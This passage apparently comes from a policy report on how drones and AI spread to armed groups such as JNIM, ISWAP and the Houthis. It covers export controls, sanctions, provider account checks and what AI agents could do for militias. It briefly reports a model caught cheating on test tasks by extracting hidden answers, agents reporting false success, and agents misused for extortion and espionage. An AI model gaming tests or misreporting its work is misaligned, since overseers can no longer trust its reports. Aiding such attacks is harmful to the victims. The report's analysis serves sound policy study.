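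The claim appears to originate in *Countering JNIM’s Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025), which a Moroccan think tank published in July 2025 and Small Wars Journal (2025) republished the following month. But the paper is about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, running offline. It suggests they could help people modify a drone's software, plan flights and find faults.

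The paper's wording also becomes firmer as it goes on. In the main discussion, it says AI tools "may be supporting" JNIM's progress, on the grounds that people in other conflicts had used offline models in this way. In the conclusion, it lists the use of these tools among several developments that appear to be strengthening the group. It cites no seized computer, defector or other direct evidence between the two passages. It also gives other explanations for JNIM's progress, including trial and error and the arrival of experienced people from the separatists.

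The paper does not support the later claim about drones that guide themselves. Its list of more than 40 drone incidents in Africa between September 2023 and June 2025 includes no AI-guided strikes. Milnes and Lyammouri mention greater onboard autonomy only as a possibility if current trends continue.

The original suggestion about language models is plausible, and more so since former Boko Haram members described how their factions used chatbots. But it is still unproven, and JNIM could have made the same modifications using a manual or with help from an experienced technician.

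Later accounts of JNIM's drones emphasise practice. At a 2026 conference in Morocco, Milnes said the skill the group showed in its FPV attack at Sévaré that April must have taken at least a year to prepare, according to Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026). Corey-Boulet and colleagues' report on the same offensive describes remote pilots, cheap equipment and training. It does not mention AI guidance, although it opens with a drone that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, which sounds like tracking software.

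### How AI-guided drones could reach armed groups

Kempkey and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that armed groups had so far gained human skills from wars, but that no one had yet observed them gaining AI capabilities this way. Armed groups can greatly expand their drone attacks without AI. In Mexico, cartel drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before any reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones.

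This conclusion fits the evidence on drones, including the Ukrainian course that taught Mali's separatists to fly them. It is too broad if it also covers chatbots, because the Islamic State sent trainers to teach ISWAP how to use those. So in at least one case an armed group has passed AI skills to another, though these did not involve software inside a weapon.

Libya is the best-known possible case of a drone choosing its own target in a civil war. In 2021 United Nations experts reported that drones had attacked forces retreating from Tripoli in 2020, and they named a Turkish model that could attack without a link to its operator. They did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target. The weapon also came from a state and was used in support of the internationally recognised government, so even if a drone did choose its target, this was not an insurgent group buying AI on the market.

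An armed group could try to buy such a drone itself. Many consumer drones can already follow a person or a car to film it, but this function is not a tested way to hit a vehicle. The group could look for something closer to a weapon on online marketplaces. A listing that advertises automatic targeting would be weak evidence of diffusion, because sellers can exaggerate what a product does and the listing does not show who bought it. A reliable investigator could buy the product and test whether it works, and a drone recovered after an attack would show that a group had obtained it.

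Capturing a drone has limited value. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Groups backed by a capable state are better placed to benefit. The United States copied a captured Iranian drone, and analysts quoted by Kempkey and colleagues warn that Iran could do the same with American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

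JNIM has a good reason to want the software because it is short of drones. Milnes told the Moroccan conference that heat, sand and failing batteries destroy drones, that the groups have no flight simulators, and that each lost drone is hard to replace. Software that saved several drones per hit would be worth far more than its price to such a group, if it also worked in the heat and dust.

Forces in Ukraine adopted target-recognition software mainly because of jamming, but steering a drone through a fibre-optic cable is a simpler remedy. Mali's separatists already have such drones, which Lawfare describes as less susceptible to electronic jamming. The cable requires no AI, although it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. If Gilli and Gilli are right that groups adopt a method when they need it to overcome a better-equipped enemy, interest in target recognition should grow once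 governments in the Sahel jam more widely and cables are no longer enough.

Governments would be more likely to notice this change than to discover a chatbot on a fighter's laptop, since an attack can leave wreckage and armed groups often publish their footage. Milnes and Lyammouri recommend a basic forensic examination of every drone that armies in the region recover, including any technical modifications. This would cost little, and finding a processor fitted for image recognition would be much stronger evidence than anything now available about JNIM. Until armies routinely examine recovered drones and share the results, the lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that the technology has not arrived.

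## Export controls on chips and AI models

Export controls require a licence before goods, software or services go to certain places or users. American officials wrote their rules on advanced AI chips with China in mind rather than insurgents, and the small processors that steer drones towards trucks are far too weak to be covered. American controls still matter in civil wars because American companies design the leading chips and run most of the chatbots that Boko Haram's factions used. A government could apply such controls when someone buys chips, copies a model file, logs in to a hosted model or becomes a customer of a cloud company.

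### Chips and rented computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, has tightened its chip rules in stages since October 2022. Under a 2023 rule, exporters need a licence, which BIS will normally refuse, to send advanced chips to Macau or any of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The embargoed countries include Sudan, Somalia, Libya and Myanmar, but not Nigeria or Mali. BIS also confirmed in May 2026 that a firm headquartered in an embargoed country needs a licence wherever it receives the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

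Until recently the rules covered the delivery of chips but not their remote use. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

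The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Linked data centres count as one, and access through a reseller also counts.

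BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already serve companies covered by the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

The data-centre rule could technically apply to a front company that an armed group had registered in Khartoum or Mogadishu, but no such company would come near the limit. The controls are also loose on the hardware that an armed group is more likely to buy. For a small number of high-end gaming chips, the 2023 rule only required exporters to notify the government, and the controls on advanced AI chips do not cover an ordinary laptop that can run a small model.

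### What 20 people need in a day

Boko Haram's AI teams had at most about 20 members. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words, and 1,000 tokens is about 750 words. If each member of a 20-person team asked 50 questions a day and each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the team would need a million tokens a day. That is probably more than Boko Haram's teams ever used.

A compressed copy of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes an index that put the price of renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour in November 2026, so the server would cost about $58 an hour. If the server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, which is a cautious assumption for a busy server, the team's daily answers take a little over eight minutes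 and cost $8. At a tenth of that speed, they would cost $80.

| How the team gets its answers | Cost per day | Share of the new rule's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month | About $13 | None, since the team rents no chips |
| A share of a busy server | About $8 | Far below 1 per cent |
| A whole eight-chip server for eight hours | About $460 | A few per cent |
| 330 B200 chips, day and night | Up to about $57,000 | 100 per cent |

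The last row assumes that a B200 costs as much to rent as a B300, though the B200 is probably cheaper. A data centre at the limit could answer the questions of several thousand such teams, far more than there are armed groups in the world. Even if the team gave its requests to AI agents that used 100 times as many tokens, it would still need only the same single server for about 14 hours a day, at a cost of $800.

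The chip rules work, to the extent they do, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in a few large buildings. Running a finished model takes so few chips that no rule based on quantity could identify an armed group. Lowering the limit to a single server would require a government to license a large part of the world's ordinary computing.

### Model files before and after publication

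The United States has tried once to control the export of model weights themselves. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its controls from chips to the weights of certain advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule then formally removed the control on weights.

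The control would have done little about armed groups even if it had survived, because it covered only weights that the developer had kept private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises it for leaving out most open models. A control on private weights makes developers more careful about where they store them and gives prosecutors another charge against a thief. But to run a private frontier model itself, an armed group would have to steal the weights and find a server big enough for them. The Houthis might conceivably manage both with Iranian help, but nobody has suggested that ISWAP could.

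American export law generally does not apply to information that anyone can obtain, such as published model files. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open models can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". Some American officials nevertheless suggested export controls on Chinese open models in 2026, in retaliation for Chinese firms' alleged copying of American ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should reduce foreseeable risks.

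American law cannot stop a company in Beijing from uploading a model in China, or a technician in Maiduguri from downloading it. It could make American repositories and cloud companies withdraw the model or offer it only to people who prove their identity. Just Security objects that identity checks would mean "destroying the core of open access" without doing much about foreign misuse. The objection is strong for small models, because one person who passes the check can copy the file for everyone else. Clinics that download a model so they don't depend on a foreign company would also have to register with one.

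Any such control would also face years of litigation. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. A law that survived these challenges would apply to future models but would not recall the 30-billion-weight models that already match the chatbots of 2024.

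### Nineteen days without two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, according to the company's statement (reproduced in Willison 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the two models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

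The Commerce Department stated in its letter that Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. This was hard to reconcile with the long-held position of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a foreigner who used software on an American server, and could not download it, had received no export. The November rule has not settled the question, because it regulates the supply of chips to data centres and not remote access to software.

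Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 through its own platforms on 1 July, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. For 19 days, neither armed groups nor legitimate users such as hospitals could use the model through an ordinary account. Access was cut off in an evening, whereas controls on drones never removed a product from the market that quickly. But that speed depended on cutting off everyone rather than distinguishing between users. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic.

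Nationality is also a poor way to identify fighters. Nearly all insurgents are non-Americans, but so are most of an American company's customers, and a supporter with an American passport could have passed the order's nationality test and opened an account for ISWAP. A group that lost access to the two models could have turned to Anthropic's older ones or to another company's, which are good enough for most of the work that former Boko Haram members described.

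The order may have a longer-lasting effect through the checks companies build in response. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let Washington exclude foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, so a second order would be politically easier at home. Doctors and aid workers abroad would bear most of the harm.

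The government has since gained another way to delay a model's release. An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. A review could hold back a dangerous model until the developer had improved its safeguards, which would help prevent misuse by armed groups and others, but it could not identify which customers were fighters after the model's release.

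### Sanctions, material support and customer checks

Laws that target named groups suit this problem better than rules about chips. The United States lists Boko Haram, ISWAP, JNIM, al-Shabaab and the Houthis as foreign terrorist organisations, and anyone within its jurisdiction who knowingly gives them material support can go to prison for up to 20 years. Support includes services, training and expert advice, so a company that knowingly sold ISWAP a chatbot subscription would have little defence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that even teaching a listed group peaceful ways to settle disputes could count as support.

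It is hard to show that an AI provider acted "knowingly", because it sees only a paid account in another country and not the team in the field that shares it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case under a related law, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by running platforms that its supporters also used. An AI provider is therefore unlikely to be liable just because it knows in general that some of its customers are terrorists. A provider that identifies such an account has to close it, and one that deliberately avoids finding out also risks liability, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

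The law is a greater threat to ISWAP's helpers. Anyone in the United States who knowingly opens or pays for an account for the group is committing a serious crime. Prosecuting a few helpers would probably hinder ISWAP more than another chip rule would, because a new helper is harder to find than a new account. But prosecutors would need the provider's records and some way to connect those records to the war. They also cannot easily reach an operative in Libya.

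Many armed groups, including the resistance in Myanmar and Mali's Tuareg separatists, are on no American terrorism list, and a provider may have no legal duty to refuse them. Some people would say it should not refuse the Myanmar groups. Deciding whether to refuse a group takes a political judgement about the war it is fighting. Governments make that judgement when they draw up a list, and a company has to make it for itself when they have not.

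Front companies weaken the lists further. In September 2025 BIS extended its licence requirements to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, including those under certain sanctions programmes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025). It suspended the extension six weeks later as part of a deal with China over rare earths. The suspension is scheduled to end on 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. An ownership test works on a conglomerate with audited accounts, but it would have been much less use against the small front companies that bought drones for the Islamic State, since such a firm can register an unlisted person as its owner.

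Another approach is to make cloud companies check who rents their computers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Later rules added narrower duties. Under the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a cloud company was expected in some cases to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, and could be aiding a violation if it didn't ask (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users and the exporter to list remote users from eight places, including Iran, Russia and North Korea (Federal Register, 2026).

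These duties concern hostile states and the parent companies of large customers. Nigeria, Mali, Sudan and Myanmar are not among the eight places. A check broad enough to catch a user who spends $8 a day would have to cover almost everyone who rents a computer, and would fail in the same way as a passport check on a Starlink account.

A narrower check, similar to the one Hadley wants for large users of stripped models, seems more worthwhile. Cloud companies could verify the identity of new customers who rent a whole server, which costs hundreds of dollars a day, and look more closely at those who pay through intermediaries. An armed group would probably have to rent such a server if it wanted a very capable model without safeguards and did not want a chatbot company reading its questions, while few clinics or village schools rent one. The check would miss groups that use laptops or subscriptions,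 but it would apply where armed groups have the fewest alternatives.

### Slower Chinese developers

Chip controls could also affect armed groups indirectly. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a rule that slows these companies may delay the models insurgents could later download. The Business Times reported on 26 November that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, adds that Moonshot prefers to rent computing abroad and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, may slip to mid-2027.

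By a rough calculation, doubling the time between open model releases from six months to a year would add three months to their average lag behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the day Moonshot published its weights, and an open model's lag grows until a better one replaces it. The lag would rise from two months to eight and average five if releases were six months apart, but would rise to 14 and average eight if they were a year apart. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure, a possible gap of up to nine months.

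The calculation assumes that each new Moonshot model arrives as close to the frontier as the last one and that no other developer fills the gap. The delay will be longer if a chip shortage also makes the models weaker, and shorter if Amazon or another American company publishes a better open model in the meantime.

Moonshot is also unlikely to lose all its overseas computing. The rule lets a data centre provide computing up to the limit without a licence, and its operator can apply to provide more. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies might move their training to China and use foreign data centres to serve customers (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Moonshot's expected delay is an internal worst-case forecast, described by unnamed people a week after the rule took effect. It is better evidence of how much the company depends on rented chips than of how long the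 delay will be.

The delayed release of GLM-5.5 by the Chinese developer Z.ai shows how hard it is to attribute a delay to the chip rules. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November and missed that date before the new rule could have had much effect. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation from American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced themselves. The chip rule may now push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two pressures together.

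Scarcity can also encourage developers to make models that are easier to run. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. If so, it needs only between a quarter and three-eighths as much memory as those models. It is still far too large for a laptop, but an armed group that owns or rents a server would benefit from the reduction. A policy that delays the largest open models but makes later ones more efficient could therefore leave armed groups little worse off.

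For most armed groups, a three-month delay before open models match closed ones would hardly matter. Successful drone programmes took about two years to get from first use to routine use, and small models can already answer ordinary technical questions. The delay would matter more for a dangerous new ability that only closed models had, because their providers could watch for misuse during those months.

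### Time gained and who pays for it

The general case for export controls is reasonable. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as balancing too little control, which gives adversaries military capabilities, against too much, which does equally serious harm. A few months' delay can be valuable if someone uses it to repair software or improve safeguards. Through licensing, a government also learns where the largest collections of chips are and who uses them. That knowledge would help officials decide which operators to contact first if a future model had a skill that made it much more dangerous than today's models and could run only on large servers.

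The export controls target China and affect armed groups only incidentally. Even against China, their record is mixed. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached the country. An armed group would need only one eight-chip server. Each server draws about 12 kilowatts, so the estimate implies enough chips for over 100,000 servers.

The chip controls still have some effect despite smuggling. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. The Chinese drone rules had no comparable effect on prices in the Sahel. Chip controls can evidently make the most powerful hardware expensive, but not an $8 share of a server in a country where the chips are legal.

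Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims, and that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. The point about companies fits the evidence well for hosted models. Anthropic's investigators found the weapons cell in Yemen by examining its accounts, and no chip rule would have revealed it. The point is weaker for a model on a fighter's own laptop, since no company provides the access. A different objection, in Lawfare, is that denying rivals the best models does not keep the United States ahead. That may be right, but a control that fails to keep the United States ahead of other states could still delay an insurgent.

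The controls mostly burden people outside these disputes. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, much of which would have gone to data centres outside China. In Sudan, which is under embargo, a university in Khartoum that wanted its own AI server would face a presumption that the licence will be refused, even though a fighter in Darfur could use a borrowed account without applying for one.

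## What AI agents could add to an armed group

Boko Haram's AI teams asked chatbots for advice, and people then carried it out. An AI agent can do some of the work itself. This matters because few armed groups have enough educated members for all the support work in a drone or propaganda programme, such as ordering parts, keeping accounts, translating, writing software, going through video and raising money.

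| Work | Could an agent of late 2026 do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes between major languages, partly for small ones | The work is all text, and a fluent reader can check it quickly |
| Paperwork | Yes | It is routine, once someone has recorded the facts |
| Media | Mostly | People still supply the footage and approve the message |
| Writing software | Much of it | The agent can run the program and see whether it works |
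| Building equipment | It could help | It can calculate and find faults, but it can't assemble or test anything |
| Buying | It could help | It can search and correspond, but someone has to receive the goods and get them across a border |
| Analysis of video | It could help | It can sort hours of footage, but mistakes about who is in the picture can kill people |
| Fundraising | It could help | It can write appeals, but it can't collect a tax at a roadblock |
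| Flying, repairs, smuggling, guard duty | No | The work is physical |

A single translator can matter a great deal to an armed group. Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian jihadist, translated Arabic texts in prison in the early 2010s, and his translations led many Indonesians to pledge allegiance to the Islamic State. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes this kind of work as a bottleneck that AI removes. A media outlet that supports the Islamic State appears to have used AI to transcribe and translate the announcement of its leader's death as early as August 2023. But translating also established Abdurrahman as an ideologue, and he went on to lead a movement. A group that uses software to translate does not develop a leader in this way.

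How much an AI agent would help an armed group raise money depends on where the money comes from. CSIS expects AI to help mainly with fraud, such as fake charities and invented humanitarian appeals, which would suit a group that relies on donations from abroad. About half of the groups in the Red Cross survey levy taxes. That takes armed men and some knowledge of who owns what, so an agent would add little beyond bookkeeping.

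### Tasks of up to 27 hours

The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate at different lengths. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

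An AI agent that succeeds half the time is more useful if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. Three independent attempts at a task would give at least one success 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). If nobody can tell, the group has to act on the first result, and a project that needs three such tasks in a row will succeed only 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). Real attempts are not independent, because a model often fails repeatedly at the same task, so retrying helps less than this. A group that uses an agent because it has no engineer is closer to being unable to judge the results.

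The measurements also leave out much of what makes work in a war difficult. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in its earlier test suite as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that messy tasks hinder AI more than they hinder people, although AI was improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. That suggests agents will eventually handle messy work, but later than tidy work.

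In the November tests, METR added a few tasks that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and that the staff judged none of the results good enough. One recent model came close, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short. Faisal adds that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the 27-hour figure is less exact than it looks.

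Agents do less well on ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tested agents on tasks from OpenAI's staff. They finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed 75 per cent of one type of complex coding task. Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, which no militia could match. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

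In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to calculate that agents at the two companies can handle tasks of only about 16 and nine minutes respectively if they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The stricter success rate explains part of the difference from 27 hours. Naam also discusses the objection that employees sometimes give agents impossible tasks, but even a generous correction for this would leave a large gap between tests and daily work.

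None of these figures measures work done for a militia. Much of a militia's office work is easier than AI research, and its standards are lower than Epoch AI's, since it needs only accounts that add up and leaflets that people can read. The results from AI companies therefore probably understate how much an agent could help with a group's paperwork and media. But METR's time horizon overstates how much an agent could help with tasks that depend on conditions at the front, because no one has written those conditions down for the agent.

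### Extortion, espionage and fraud

Criminals and spies have already handed long jobs to agents. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and then threatened to publish it. The agent did much of the technical work, chose what to steal, calculated ransom demands from the victims' finances and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic discovered the operation on its own service and closed the accounts.

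Three months later Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The agent made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

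An armed group could want to do the same, especially one that has lost its territory and the taxes it collected there. So far such groups have been poor at it. Yeo recounts that the Islamic State's hacking team of 2016 and 2017 did little more than deface websites and steal data, and CSIS considers terrorist groups generally less capable than criminals who work only for money. An agent could make up for some of the missing technical skill. Agents are also unusually well suited to this work because, unlike building a drone, it happens entirely on computers and gives quick feedback on whether each step has succeeded.

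The August 2025 report contains a third case that may be more relevant to armed groups. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at American companies, and their wages went to the regime. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. The case is good evidence that AI can replace long training in at least one skilled occupation, but it is not evidence of an agent working alone, because the workers used the model as an assistant.

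The nearest case from a civil war is still the weapons cell in Yemen, where an agent could write simulation software but people had to build and fire the rocket. All of these cases come from a single provider, so they are a poor guide to how often agents are used elsewhere.

### What would hold a group back

Physical limits are the hardest to overcome. A group with a perfect drone design but no batteries cannot fly the drone, however good its agent is.

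Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the flexible guidance of a human adviser with the security of working alone, because there is no second person who might talk. This will appeal to movements that kill suspected informers. However, a hosted agent may spend hours in a group's files and email, so the provider can have a much fuller record than a few questions to a chatbot would leave. Governments already have software that can transcribe and translate intercepted telephone calls and rank them by apparent threat, according to CSIS, so careless talk is more dangerous than it was.

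A group can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on a laptop, but agents use far more computing than chatbots do. Suppose a long task requires the model to write 200,000 tokens and the laptop generates ten per second. The task would take about five and a half hours and, at 100 watts, use a little over half a kilowatt-hour. One large solar panel can supply that on a sunny day, but that power is then unavailable for charging radios or drone batteries. A hosted agent runs on the provider's computers, so it needs hardly any local power, and the user can disconnect while it works.

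Language is a smaller obstacle in an armed group's dealings with the outside world than in its work at home. An agent can write to a wholesaler in fluent English or Chinese, but it would handle informants' reports in Kanuri or Tamasheq, the language of Mali's Tuareg, less well because models are weaker in these languages. An agent can also carry a mistranslation through twenty further steps before anyone sees the result, whereas a chatbot's mistranslation produces one bad answer that a reader may notice.

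This makes errors the most important limit for groups without their own specialists. Agents can produce work that looks finished but is not. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on test tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could detect this because its staff knew what an honest solution looked like. A commander who has asked for flight software sees only that the agent has reported success, and may not learn that the software is faulty until the drone comes down in enemy territory.

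Such experience will make groups careful. According to CSIS, guns and a few kinds of bomb account for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Commanders will probably trust an agent with leaflets and accounts long before they trust it with explosives.

Leaders might fear losing control to an agent or to the people who run it, though this is mostly inference. In Nigeria, they allowed only a few trusted members to use chatbots. An agent with access to the group's money and correspondence gives its operator much more power than a chatbot does, and a captured laptop would reveal more. But software does not defect to a rival or start its own faction, which is how insurgent leaders have lost many valuable people. Sponsors may also hesitate. CSIS notes that if a state gives an armed group advanced AI, the group might develop abilities the state did not want it to have.

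But long wars also give a movement more reason to let AI take over intelligence and coordination work, as experienced people die or leave. Kempkey and colleagues consider this plausible but dependent on the setting. A leader who would otherwise refuse to delegate this work may accept it after losing half of the staff.

### Agents as recruiters

Yeo thinks an agent that recruits is the more insidious danger. He draws on the case of Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian recruiter who moved to Syria and won followers at home through Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016. Wanndy gained their trust through informal, personal conversation, which takes time and so limits how many people one recruiter can reach. An agent could in principle look for vulnerable people, approach them under an invented identity, keep up thousands of such conversations and steer the most receptive into private groups.

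For this to work, the agent has to be persuasive and make a credible first contact. Yeo believes that existing models are already persuasive enough. Making credible contact requires social media accounts that pass as human. Yeo acknowledges there is no evidence that anyone has used chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way. In the known cases, chatbots reinforced beliefs that the users already held, and no group was operating the chatbots. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had become attached to a chatbot that encouraged him. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots.

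The argument is also much stronger for sympathisers abroad than for fighters in a civil war. Armed groups recruit most local fighters through relatives, neighbours, wages, grievances and force. In Chad, only about 13 per cent of people were online in early 2025, so an agent could not reach most of the young men a group around Lake Chad might want to recruit. It could reach donors, propagandists and a few foreign volunteers with technical skills. Even with these audiences, as CSIS points out, most propaganda fails, and recruiters have often met people in person to complete recruitment that began online.

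Yeo would ban AI agents from contacting people unasked, even for good purposes, and would have platforms tie each account to a person. Recruiters would ignore the law, so its effect would depend on how well platforms detected fake accounts. Better detection seems worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce recruitment, because fraudsters use fake accounts too. But tying every account to a verified person would be dangerous in places like Myanmar, where people already risk their safety by registering a satellite terminal in their own name.

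### Doing without the specialist

An armed group that needs a programmer, a video editor or an accountant now has to find someone who is willing, capable and not an informer, and then keep that person alive. If an AI agent did the work, the group would instead have to keep an account open or a computer running. This should help small and isolated groups most, because a large movement can recruit from many thousands of people and a group with a rich sponsor can ask for trainers. The death of one expert would do less damage, but a provider could cut off the group's help with translation, bookkeeping and programming all at once by closing one account. The loss would be worst for a group that had let its own people's skills lapse.

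Kempkey and colleagues raise the larger possibility that AI could shorten the decades of training, funding and supply through which a sponsor like Iran builds a network of allied groups. This is their least confident claim about terrorism, because AI has not yet enabled groups to coordinate in ways they could not before. An agent can keep a shared calendar and translate between allies, but the alliance between JNIM and Mali's separatists, who had previously fought each other, required leaders willing to make a deal and commanders who would stick to it.

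The group also still needs at least one member who understands the work well enough to reject a bad result. That person needs some technical background, but less skill than a specialist, and can supervise several kinds of work, so the group needs fewer technical staff. People still do everything away from the computer, such as flying the drones, bringing parts across the desert, replacing motors clogged with sand, collecting taxes and persuading villagers not to report the group to the army.

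## A forecast of which groups get which AI, and how soon

Drones took years to spread from their first users to routine use by many armed groups, while chatbots reached at least two groups much faster. Splitting the time into separate delays helps explain the difference and gives a rough forecast for AI agents that readers can check and change. The forecast is only illustrative, because the drone figures come from a handful of groups, the chatbot figures come from one war, and the agent figures are judgements.

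### Four delays and their sum

The time T that an ability takes to spread among armed groups is the sum of four delays:

T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄

- t₁ runs from the first working use, by a developer, an army or a state-backed group, until ordinary customers can buy or download the ability.
- t₂ runs from then until a first armed group tries it.
- t₃ is the time that group needs to make it routine.
- t₄ runs from then until about ten armed groups use it in their operations. Ten is an arbitrary number, and less than 3 per cent of the groups in the Red Cross survey.

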